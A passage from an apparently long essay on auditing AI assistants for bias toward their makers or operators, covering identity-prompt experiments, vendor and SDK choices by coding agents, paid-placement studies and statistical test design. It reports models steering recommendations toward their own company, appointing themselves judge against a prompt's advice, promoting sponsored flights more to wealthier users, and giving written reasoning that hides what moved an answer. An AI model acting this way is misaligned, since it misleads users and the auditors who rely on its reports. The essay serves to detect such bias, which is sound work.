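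Giving one model two identities also makes it possible to separate the effect of the identity line from any lean that stays the same. Let $D$ be the rating of the GPT-powered option minus that of the Gemini-powered one, $F$ the fixed lean and $I$ the effect of the identity line. If the two lines have equal and opposite effects, then

$$D_{\text{ChatGPT}} = F + I, \qquad D_{\text{Gemini}} = F - I$$

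For the hospital chatbot, GPT-4o's difference was +0.15 when the prompt called it ChatGPT and −0.55 when the prompt called it Gemini. That gives $F = -0.20$ and $I = 0.35$. Apart from the effect of the identity line, GPT-4o leaned towards the rival's chatbot, but calling it ChatGPT reversed that lean. An auditor who tested it only under its true name would have seen a small preference for OpenAI's technology and might have attributed it to the weights, even though the weights favoured the rival's.

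Tech Trenches' *The Bias Lives in the Weights* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same experiments. It argues that the label in the prompt only decides which side wins, while "the reflex to pick a side at all is trained in". This is partly right. Both models still paired words such as "me" and "myself" with pleasant words when they had no system prompt, so training probably did leave them with a general preference for whatever they identify with. But that preference doesn't favor any company until something gives the model an identity. For GPT-4o in the API, removing the identity line removed the preference for its own name without any retraining. The title is therefore misleading about who can fix the problem. The essay also describes the effects on decisions as large in 11 of 12 conditions, but the paper reports that the identity line's influence was statistically significant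 in 11 of 12.

### Four identical proposals

In *LLMs Play Favorites*, Pinkowish applied the same idea to a purchase. A procurement assistant must recommend one of four AI model suppliers to a fictional company, Felloak: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the Chinese developer Z.ai. The proposals give prices, speeds and benchmark results, and are identical except for the supplier's name. Pinkowish rotated their order and ran more than 5,000 trials on two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 mini and the downloadable gpt-oss-120b), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

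In the "depersonalized" version, the system prompt describes the assistant's job and doesn't mention who made it. In the "stated creator" version, the prompt names one of the four suppliers as the model's creator, which is usually false. Two further scenarios change the proposals. One gives the suppliers different strengths, such as a lower price but worse benchmark results, with no guidance on which matters more. In the other, one supplier's statement includes an inconspicuous warning that it will keep customers' data indefinitely and may share it. If that supplier were the supposed creator and the model still picked it, the model would be favoring it despite a real drawback.

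Position alone had a large effect, as the share of recommendations for each place in the list shows.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.2% | 15.1% | 14.7% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 22.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35.3% | 15.9% | 21.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.1% | 12.2% | 19.5% | 40.2% |

Pinkowish describes the effect as most pronounced in Claude, which is true of the first and last places combined, but GPT-5.4 mini has the widest gap between any two places, at 28 points.

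When the prompt didn't say who created the model, both OpenAI models still picked OpenAI far more often than the identical proposals could justify. Pinkowish considers this the purest scenario because only training is left to explain the choice. He is right that a stated identity can't explain it, but OpenAI's fame could, so the result needs the usual comparison with Claude and Gemini. A model can also learn its own identity in training. If it has, leaving the creator out of the prompt doesn't remove that identity, and the preference may work just as Lehr and colleagues describe.

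Pinkowish shared the work on Hacker News as "Telling an LLM who made it changes which vendor it recommends". For an auditor, the version that tells the model who created it is the more useful half of the design. Each model gets all four creators in turn, so its average choice across them estimates its fixed lean, and the change when a supplier is named as its creator estimates the effect of the identity line.

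### The Quiet Bundling

The most striking evidence on premise 4 comes from Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter's account of experiments on coding agents. The work began with a class project, for which Claude Code had built a "council" of five companies' models and made Claude the chairman that combined their answers.

Free Systems tested Claude Opus 4.6 in the command-line version of Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in the command-line version of Codex. Both agents first reviewed 25 pieces of Python code that were randomly labeled as written by Claude, Codex or a human, or left without an author label. Neither agent rated code with its own company's label meaningfully higher, and both rated code labeled as human-written slightly higher.

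The result was very different when the agents wrote code. They received 25 programs, each missing one function that had to call an AI model. The programs contained no AI code or keys, so the agent had to choose a software development kit (SDK), the package through which a program uses a company's service. In one condition, the agent chose freely. In another, the prompt listed the Anthropic and OpenAI SDKs with identical descriptions. In a third, the prompt described the rival's SDK as faster and better documented, and included invented benchmark figures. Each agent completed every program five times in each condition, for a total of 750 runs.

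When free to choose an SDK, Claude used Anthropic's in more than 80% of runs and Codex used OpenAI's in essentially all of them. When the prompt described the rival company's SDK as better, Codex mostly switched to it, but Claude did not.

In the last experiment, the agents designed evaluation systems for 30 serious settings, such as certifying elections or settling contract disputes, over 1,200 runs. In half of them the agent appointed one model to a position of authority, and in the other half it assigned an evaluator to each of four models' outputs. The prompt included no list of candidates, a list of four, or that list plus a recommendation of either the agent's main rival or Gemini. Without a recommendation, both agents tended to appoint their own models, although Codex did so less consistently when it had a list. When the prompt recommended another model, Codex usually followed the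 advice, while Claude still usually appointed itself.

Free Systems then put the same conditions to the same Claude model through the API, without Claude Code around it.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | In Claude Code | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Anthropic's SDK although the prompt described OpenAI's as better | 88% | 16% |
| Appointed itself judge although the prompt recommended a competitor | 92% | 7% |

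Across all the SDK conditions, Claude chose Anthropic's SDK in only 22% of API runs and OpenAI's in most. An auditor with only API access would have reported that Claude tilts away from Anthropic, which would have been badly wrong for people who use Claude Code.

Free Systems traces the SDK result to a skill called claude-api. Claude Code has a list of skills, each with a short description of when to use it, and this one is for programs that use Anthropic's SDK. Free Systems notes that the description is strictly an activation rule, not an instruction to prefer Anthropic. But in one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the benchmarks seemed designed to push it toward OpenAI, cited the skill description, and chose Anthropic.

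The API comparison is strong evidence that something in Claude Code causes the tilt. It's weaker evidence that the skill does, because leaving out Claude Code also removes the identity line, the tools and every other instruction. The quoted reasoning doesn't identify the cause either, since it cites both the skill and the fact that "I'm Claude". Written reasoning can also be a poor record of what caused an answer. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models how many spots all living giraffes have, and told them that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude's estimates moved towards the side that would trigger the donation, while Claude repeatedly claimed in its reasoning to be giving an honest figure.

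For the judge result, the skill doesn't even appear in a trace. Free Systems therefore says only that the model "likely" picks up a general cue from Claude Code that it is Claude and should prefer Claude. The identity experiments make this plausible, but they used older models and a different task. A small experiment could settle both questions by running the model through the API with the identity line alone, the skill description alone, both, and neither.

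Free Systems concludes that the recommendation a developer gets "isn't really the model's recommendation, but the wrapper's." That goes too far, because the experiment didn't test a different model in Claude Code. If GPT-5.3 read the same skill description and showed no tilt, the tilt would depend on both the text and how Claude responds to it.

### The same company, a different task

Other experiments don't support a general rule that Claude favours Anthropic in Anthropic's own harness while OpenAI's models are easily swayed. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Code and Codex to grade a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code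 but not in Codex.

The pattern changed again outside a coding harness, when Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no preference for their maker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

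*DecisionBench* (2026) let models delegate parts of a job to others in a pool of eleven, and compared how often they chose a model from their own maker with the rate expected from random choice. GPT-5.5 did so at 3.65 times the chance rate, although on only 52 occasions. Anthropic's models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its maker's models at 0.70 times the chance rate. Random choice is a crude benchmark because some models in the pool are better than others, but the results are hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking of models by how much they favor their makers. Catal and colleagues' coding tests also showed larger tilts in agentic work than in direct answers. An auditor who finds a tilt in cloud services or grading therefore still has to test speakers separately.

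### Who did it, and whether they meant to

Suppose three shopping assistants each recommend their operator's kitchen speaker in 60% of answers, against a benchmark of 40%. One operator wrote "Prefer our own devices" in the system prompt. Another wrote only that the assistant belongs to the company, and the model favored the company's speaker without being told to. The third wrote neither, but its model learned from many web pages that praise the speaker. Collecting more answers won't show which operator meant to steer the recommendations, because different company decisions can produce the same answers.

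The skill's activation rule contains no stated preference for any company. *ss-claude-api*, a public copy of the skill from the Opus 4.6 period, instructs the model to use the skill when code imports Anthropic's software or the user asks for the Claude API, but not when code imports OpenAI's software or for general programming. *Claude API skill*, Anthropic's own documentation, gives similar conditions. Under this wording, Free Systems' unfinished programs shouldn't have activated the skill, because they imported nothing and the free-choice prompt named no company. But a model has to read the skill's description to decide whether it applies, and reading it may have been enough to tilt the model's choice.

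The tilt can be attributed to the operator, because Anthropic supplied both the skill and the identity line, even if the identity line turns out to matter more. The model alone doesn't fully explain the tilt, since the same weights chose Anthropic's SDK in 22% of API runs. The tilt also doesn't show that Anthropic wanted it, because a company that only wanted its documentation to load at the right moment might write the same rule. Another published wording, *claude-api AI Agent Skill*, instructs the model to look for other providers' code or a request to keep the program neutral, and to stop and tell the user if it finds either. This protects people who have already chosen a rival, but it does little for someone starting with an empty file.

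Anthropic could defend the rule on the grounds that any company documents its own product best and that someone who uses Claude Code probably already has an Anthropic account. Both points are fair when the prompt leaves the choice open. They're less convincing when the user's prompt describes the rival's SDK as better, and hardly apply to choosing the judge of an election dispute. An easy remedy would be to add matching descriptions for rival SDKs and measure the choices again. If the tilt shrank, an operator that went back to the one-sided list would be doing so deliberately, like one that knowingly keeps a gap in its search index.

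When unaffiliated models share a tilt, they may have learned it from public text, and neither verdict is warranted. Catal and colleagues cite research in which models tended to use widely adopted software libraries and overlook less popular ones that work equally well. That tendency may be why Claude chose OpenAI's SDK through the API. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs?*, three downloadable models reviewed work that carried other models' names. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred Anthropic's models and was cautious about its own family, so a model can favour a company that had no part in making it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was most lenient towards OpenAI names, and testing only that model would have suggested loyalty to its maker.

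If the operator's model shows the tilt more strongly than equally informed comparison models do, it is reasonable to attribute the tilt to the model. The tilt then counts as operator favouritism because the operator trained the model, though the training may have had another purpose. Claude's preference for Anthropic in the investment question shows how hard this is to judge. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about *Value Leakage* reanalysed the data and found that Gemini reproduced most of the shift in Claude's estimates for Anthropic. Treutlein, a co-author of the paper, replied that Gemini's shift disappears once one accounts for answers that discuss the particular company, while Claude's doesn't, and that Claude also favours Anthropic in two less ambiguous tasks. Gemini also isn't an ideal comparison, because Google has invested in Anthropic.

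The post also considers whether Anthropic intended the bias. The constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude describes Claude as central to the company's commercial success, which could teach a preference for Anthropic. But it also says Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. Betley and colleagues conclude that the bias is probably unintended. A published document can't prove that, but it is evidence about intent that Claude's answers can't provide. Their paper warns that inferring a model's values from its behaviour "carries the risk of mistaken attribution", and inferring a company's motives from that behaviour is even less direct.

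Anthropic has announced that CodeRabbit, JetBrains, Resolve AI and Warp, which make tools for programmers, now bundle the claude-api skill. If one of those tools began to choose Anthropic's SDK more often, attributing the change to "the operator" would be too vague, because Anthropic wrote the text and benefits from it, while the deployer installed it and may not know that it affects anything beyond code quality. An investigator should first remove the skill from that tool and check whether the tilt goes away, because Free Systems tested only Claude Code and the effect may not carry over.

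A retailer could produce the same kind of tilt without installing anything. Suppose HomeCo runs another company's model and writes "You are HomeCo's assistant" in the system prompt. The assistant might then start to favour HomeCo's house-brand speaker, even if neither company intended it to. The Kingo experiments make this plausible even for a company the model has never encountered. To check, the auditor can replace HomeCo with a rival's name in that line and see whether the preference moves to the rival's speaker. If it does, the tilt comes from HomeCo in the sense that its line set the direction, and HomeCo can change that line the same day. The tilt also depends on how the model responds to an assigned identity, which its maker can correct only through further training.

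In one study of paid placement, the tilt can clearly be attributed to the operator. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models act as a travel company's booking assistant. The system prompt suggested, but didn't require, prioritizing airlines that paid the company a commission. The user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines can't explain the result.

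The rate still varied widely by model. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive flight in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. A deployer that compared these models and picked Grok for its sales would share responsibility for the extra 55 percentage points over Claude, but one that had never seen the figures would not have chosen that increase. The written request to prioritize sponsors already establishes the intent to promote them. The rates are not further evidence of intent, because the same request produced all three, and a company whose assistant promotes sponsors 28% of the time may have wanted this just as much as one whose assistant does so 83% of the time.

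Some of the behaviour may also go beyond what the company asked for. In the experiment, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed wealthy and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poor. They had no pricing policy and were responding to hints of wealth in the users' requests, but to an outsider the difference would look like a policy of charging richer customers more. An investigator who suspects such a policy needs the system prompt, its change history, and any tests the operator ran before changing it.

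## How many runs a test needs, and whether it describes the live product

Every test so far compares recommendation rates, and a rate estimated from only a few answers can be far from the true one. Suppose the operator's model and a comparison model would each recommend the operator's kitchen speaker in 40% of answers to a question. If an auditor asks each model the question ten times, there is about a one in eight chance that the operator's model will recommend the speaker at least 30 percentage points more often than the comparison model.

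### How much answers vary

In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) ran 32 Swiss-German prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity on 45 or 46 days between January and March 2026. The average overlap in cited sources from one day to the next was 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the topic.

Updates to the web or the assistants could explain some of that change, so the researchers also repeated each prompt up to ten times and compared answers given within 24 hours of each other. The overlap in sources was 0.32 to 0.43, almost the same as between days, so chance seems to account for most of the daily change. For brands, the overlap was 0.45 to 0.59 between days but only 0.33 to 0.48 within a day. The passage of time shouldn't make answers more alike, so the two collections probably differed in some other way, which weakens the comparison for sources too.

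*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved different sources while the wording of the answers stayed similar, so it is better to measure variation in the recommendations directly. For *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer collected 60,000 answers from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, running each of 200 prompts 50 times per assistant in each of two countries. Two answers from the same assistant to the same prompt put different items first 32% of the time.

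Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per prompt for tracking brands and eight for tracking sources. They estimate that seven runs bring the standard error of a brand's mention rate (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) below 10 percentage points. But they drew those seven runs from a set of ten and treated the average of the ten as the true value. The error calculated this way would be zero at ten runs, however unpredictable the assistant was.

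They acknowledge that their errors are a lower bound, and the shortfall can be calculated from their figures. The standard error for one run was 37 points, so for $n$ fresh runs it is about $37/\sqrt{n}$. That is 14 points with seven runs. Reaching 10 points takes about 14 runs, or 25 for a brand that appears in half of all answers. With a standard error of 10 points, the 95% interval still extends about 20 points either side of the estimate.

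Finding out which product an assistant usually puts first can take even more runs. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data, eight runs were almost always enough to identify the most frequent first item when it led the runner-up by at least 40 points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough 51% of the time, and 25 runs only 60%.

### Why the prompt is the unit of evidence

Repeating a prompt gives a better estimate for that prompt, but not for shoppers' questions in general. One prompt in *Ask Again* asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first in every answer, and Perplexity never listed it. Fourteen of the paper's 200 prompts produced a gap like this between at least two assistants. If an auditor compared ChatGPT with Perplexity on one shopping prompt and found the same gap for a speaker made by OpenAI, the measured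 tilt would be 100 points. Another thousand runs of that prompt would confirm the tilt, but they wouldn't show whether the two assistants differ on any other question.

Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so ten answers to one prompt provide less information than one answer to each of ten prompts. Jack and colleagues therefore treat the prompt as the unit of analysis. Their intervals were appreciably wider when they resampled whole prompts than when they treated every observation as independent.

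The effect on sample size is easy to calculate. Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference between a 45% recommendation rate for the operator's model and 30% for the comparison model. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large if it exists. The number of independent answers needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[0.45 \times 0.55 + 0.30 \times 0.70]}{(0.45 - 0.30)^2} \approx 160$$

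where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. If the auditor runs each prompt $m$ times, this number must be multiplied by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7. The auditor then needs about 590 answers per model, or some 60 prompts.

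| Runs per prompt | Prompts per model | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 71 | 355 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 |
| 50 | 51 | 2,550 |

Going from 10 runs per prompt to 50 reduces the number of prompts needed by nine but requires 1,950 more answers in total. More runs can't reduce the requirement below 48 prompts (160 × 0.3).

These figures assume that each model receives a separate set of prompts. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number, because a prompt that suits the operator's speaker tends to raise its rate with both. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' true rates across prompts, the number of prompts is approximately

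$$160 \times \left[\rho(1 - r) + \frac{1 - \rho}{m}\right]$$

With ten runs and $\rho = 0.3$, this gives about 35 prompts when $r$ is 0.5 and 21 when $r$ is 0.8. The prompts still have to represent what shoppers ask, which is harder with 21 than with 60.

Smaller tilts require far larger tests. Detecting the difference between rates of 35% and 30% takes about 510 prompts per model, with ten runs of each prompt and a separate set of prompts for each model. If a test with 20 prompts finds no tilt, it may have been too small to detect one.

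The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the real value will differ between products and models. Martinez recommends estimating the variation in a pilot study first. He also recommends three to five paraphrases of each question, but five ways of asking for a small kitchen speaker form one cluster rather than five independent prompts. Answers collected on the same day also form a cluster, since a news story about the speaker could affect all of them.

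### Errors in counting brands

A program usually has to find the brand names in thousands of answers, and its mistakes can make a model appear to favor a brand. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, describes such an error in an earlier version of his own study. His program searched for the letters "ey" to find the consulting firm EY, so it also counted "they", "key" and "journey". Correcting the error reduced the number of answers counted as naming EY from 2,912 to 437 and moved EY from first to sixth among the ten consulting firms.

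The same could happen with speakers. A search for Amazon's "Echo" will match a sentence about the echo in a tiled kitchen, while a search for "Google" will miss an answer that recommends the Nest Audio without naming its maker. These mistakes don't necessarily cancel out when an auditor compares two models. A model that writes longer answers will use "they" and "key" more often, so it would appear to favour EY.

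Language models avoid some of these errors, but they differ in what they count as a recommendation. When Jack and colleagues had two models extract the recommended brands from each answer, the lists overlapped by only 0.65 to 0.67. The researchers counted a brand only if both models identified it, which removes doubtful cases but misses some real recommendations. Martinez advises using a judge from a different family than the model under test and not telling it which condition an answer came from. People should also check a sample. In *Ask Again*, two annotators checked 180 answers and found that the first item was never wrong and that 1.1% of the full lists contained errors.

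A test also needs a rule for counting blank answers. In Żatuchin's February data, GPT-5.2 returned 136 blank answers out of 1,250, and the other two systems returned none. He reports results both without the blanks, which measures what GPT-5.2 recommends when it answers, and with them, which measures how often a user would see each brand.

### Too many comparisons, and prompts chosen too late

An auditor who tests 20 product categories at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and no tilt exists. Żatuchin ran 450 tests of whether pairs of brands tended to appear together. At the 5% level, 53 were significant, compared with about 22 expected by chance. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, 26 remained. No pair could pass Holm's stricter correction, which limits the chance of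 even one false alarm, because he used only 2,000 random permutations.

Corrections can't account for comparisons that nobody reports. Suppose an auditor tries 100 prompts and publishes the 20 with the largest gaps. Some of those gaps will be due to chance and will shrink when someone repeats the prompts. Others may be real, but 20 prompts chosen for their gaps are still poor evidence about the questions shoppers normally ask. The auditor should therefore choose the prompts, the main measure and the rules for excluding answers before seeing any answers.

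Collecting answers until the gap becomes significant raises the risk of a false positive in the same way. Martinez suggests continuing until the interval is narrow enough to make the decision, which is safer because the stopping point doesn't depend on which model is ahead.

The source of the prompts also matters. Prompts that the *Ask Again* researchers wrote themselves produced more stable answers than prompts from public datasets, so an auditor's own questions may make an assistant look more consistent than it is. An auditor's own questions can also include brand names by mistake. Żatuchin first described his 250 prompts as free of brand names, but 55 named a brand from his sample. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their questions from public records of real chatbot conversations and kept the original spelling, although the people in those records are more interested in technology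 than most shoppers.

### How quickly a saved context ages

A fixed-context test covers only the pages the auditor saved, while the live assistant may read different ones the next day. Martinez reports a study by Kirsten and colleagues in which the pages cited by Google's AI Overviews overlapped by 18% across two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Some of that change would have occurred even between two searches on the same afternoon, so the 18% alone doesn't show how much of it was due to the passage of time. An auditor can estimate this by repeating each search several times on both dates and comparing the overlap between dates with the overlap within each date.

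New pages don't always change the overall result. Żatuchin repeated his study in September 2026, seven months after the first round. The sets of brands named by Perplexity, which searches the web, overlapped by 0.67 between the two dates, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for two models without search. Perplexity's answers had also become about a third shorter. But each brand's average share of recommendations across all prompts and systems hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.994). The fact that two of the three systems didn't search helps explain this stability. Still, an old saved context may describe an average over many prompts better than it describes any one answer.

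### The developer interface and the consumer app

Even a context saved today may differ from what the app uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to a company's consumer website and then to its API, typically 0.17 seconds after capturing the website's answer. On average, the website and the API shared only 12.0% of the domains they displayed for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

The short delay makes changes in the web an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out chance. In Schulte and colleagues' study, repeated ChatGPT answers shared only 23% of their sources. That makes an overlap of 12% less remarkable than it would be if repeated answers normally shared all their sources, but the two figures come from different prompts and dates, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

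Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use a measure that allows for this:

$$P_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{s}_{AA} + \bar{s}_{BB}) - \bar{s}_{AB}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{AA}$ is the average similarity between repeated answers from system $A$, $\bar{s}_{BB}$ is the same for system $B$, and $\bar{s}_{AB}$ is the average similarity between the two systems' answers. A result of zero means switching systems changes the answer no more than asking the same system again. They compared assistants this way and found a similarity of 0.69 within an assistant and 0.51 between assistants, a difference of 0.18. An auditor could use the same measure to compare the app ($A$) with the API ($B$).

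Apps and APIs still differ when neither searches. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on nine sets of test questions. They switched off the tools in ChatGPT and Claude and instructed Gemini not to search. The APIs were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the apps. Adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' system prompts, or changing the API's settings, did not reliably close the gap. The researchers matched each app to the closest available API model, so some of the gap may come from differences between model versions.

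These differences are in accuracy, and the gap for product recommendations could be larger or smaller. An auditor also can't measure the gap once and use it to correct every later API result. In *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, several differences between ChatGPT and the API reversed direction when the GPT version changed.

### Personal history

Most of these tests used new or logged-out sessions, but a regular user's assistant may draw on saved facts and old conversations. Jack and colleagues give a rough idea of the possible effect. When they changed the buyer's description, 67–75% of the recommended mid-market brands changed. The description accounts for only part of that change, because their lists also varied when they repeated an identical prompt. The descriptions were also explicit, whereas an assistant has to infer a buyer's needs from old conversations.

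An auditor can test the effect of user history by creating accounts with scripted histories. One account might have asked for help with the operator's doorbell, another for help with a rival's, and a third might have no history. Staying with a brand the user already owns can be sensible, so the auditor checks whether owning the rival's doorbell increases recommendations of the rival's speaker as much as owning the operator's doorbell increases recommendations of the operator's speaker.

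### Testing fixed pages and the live app on the same day

The best way to connect a fixed-context test to the product is to sample both on the same date with the same prompts. For each prompt, the auditor asks the live app and the API at the same moment and saves the pages the API retrieves and the sources the app displays. Wang and colleagues held every session until all were ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds. Later that day, the auditor gives each saved set of pages to every model, in balanced order. Because an app may read pages it doesn't display, the auditor could also publish test pages for the app to open, as LIVE-GEO did.

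The auditor should repeat this test on several dates, each time also rerunning it with the pages from the first date. If the answers from those old pages change by more than they normally vary between runs, the model or its API settings have probably changed. If they stay the same but the answers from new pages differ, the new pages are more likely the cause.

The two tests will rarely give exactly the same tilt, so the auditor first has to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Suppose the fixed-context test finds a tilt of 12 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 22, and the live test finds 8 points, with an interval from −2 to 18. Only the first tilt is statistically significant, but the difference between them is just 4 points. If the tests are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −10 to 18, so chance could explain it.

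| Fixed pages | Live app | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Similar tilt | Whether comparison models share it, since familiarity bias would appear in both tests |
| No tilt | Tilt | The model's search queries, the index, product feeds, the deployment layer and personal history |
| Tilt | No tilt | Whether the live pages favour rivals, or the app uses a different model or instructions |
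| No tilt | No tilt | Whether the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a tilt that matters |

A tilt that appears only on fixed pages didn't affect shoppers on the dates tested, so it would be wrong to report that the app favours the operator's speaker. But current reviews that favour the rival's speaker may be cancelling out the model's preference, which could affect shoppers once the reviews change. The auditor can test this by giving the live app's model the same instructions and a set of pages that treats both speakers equally.
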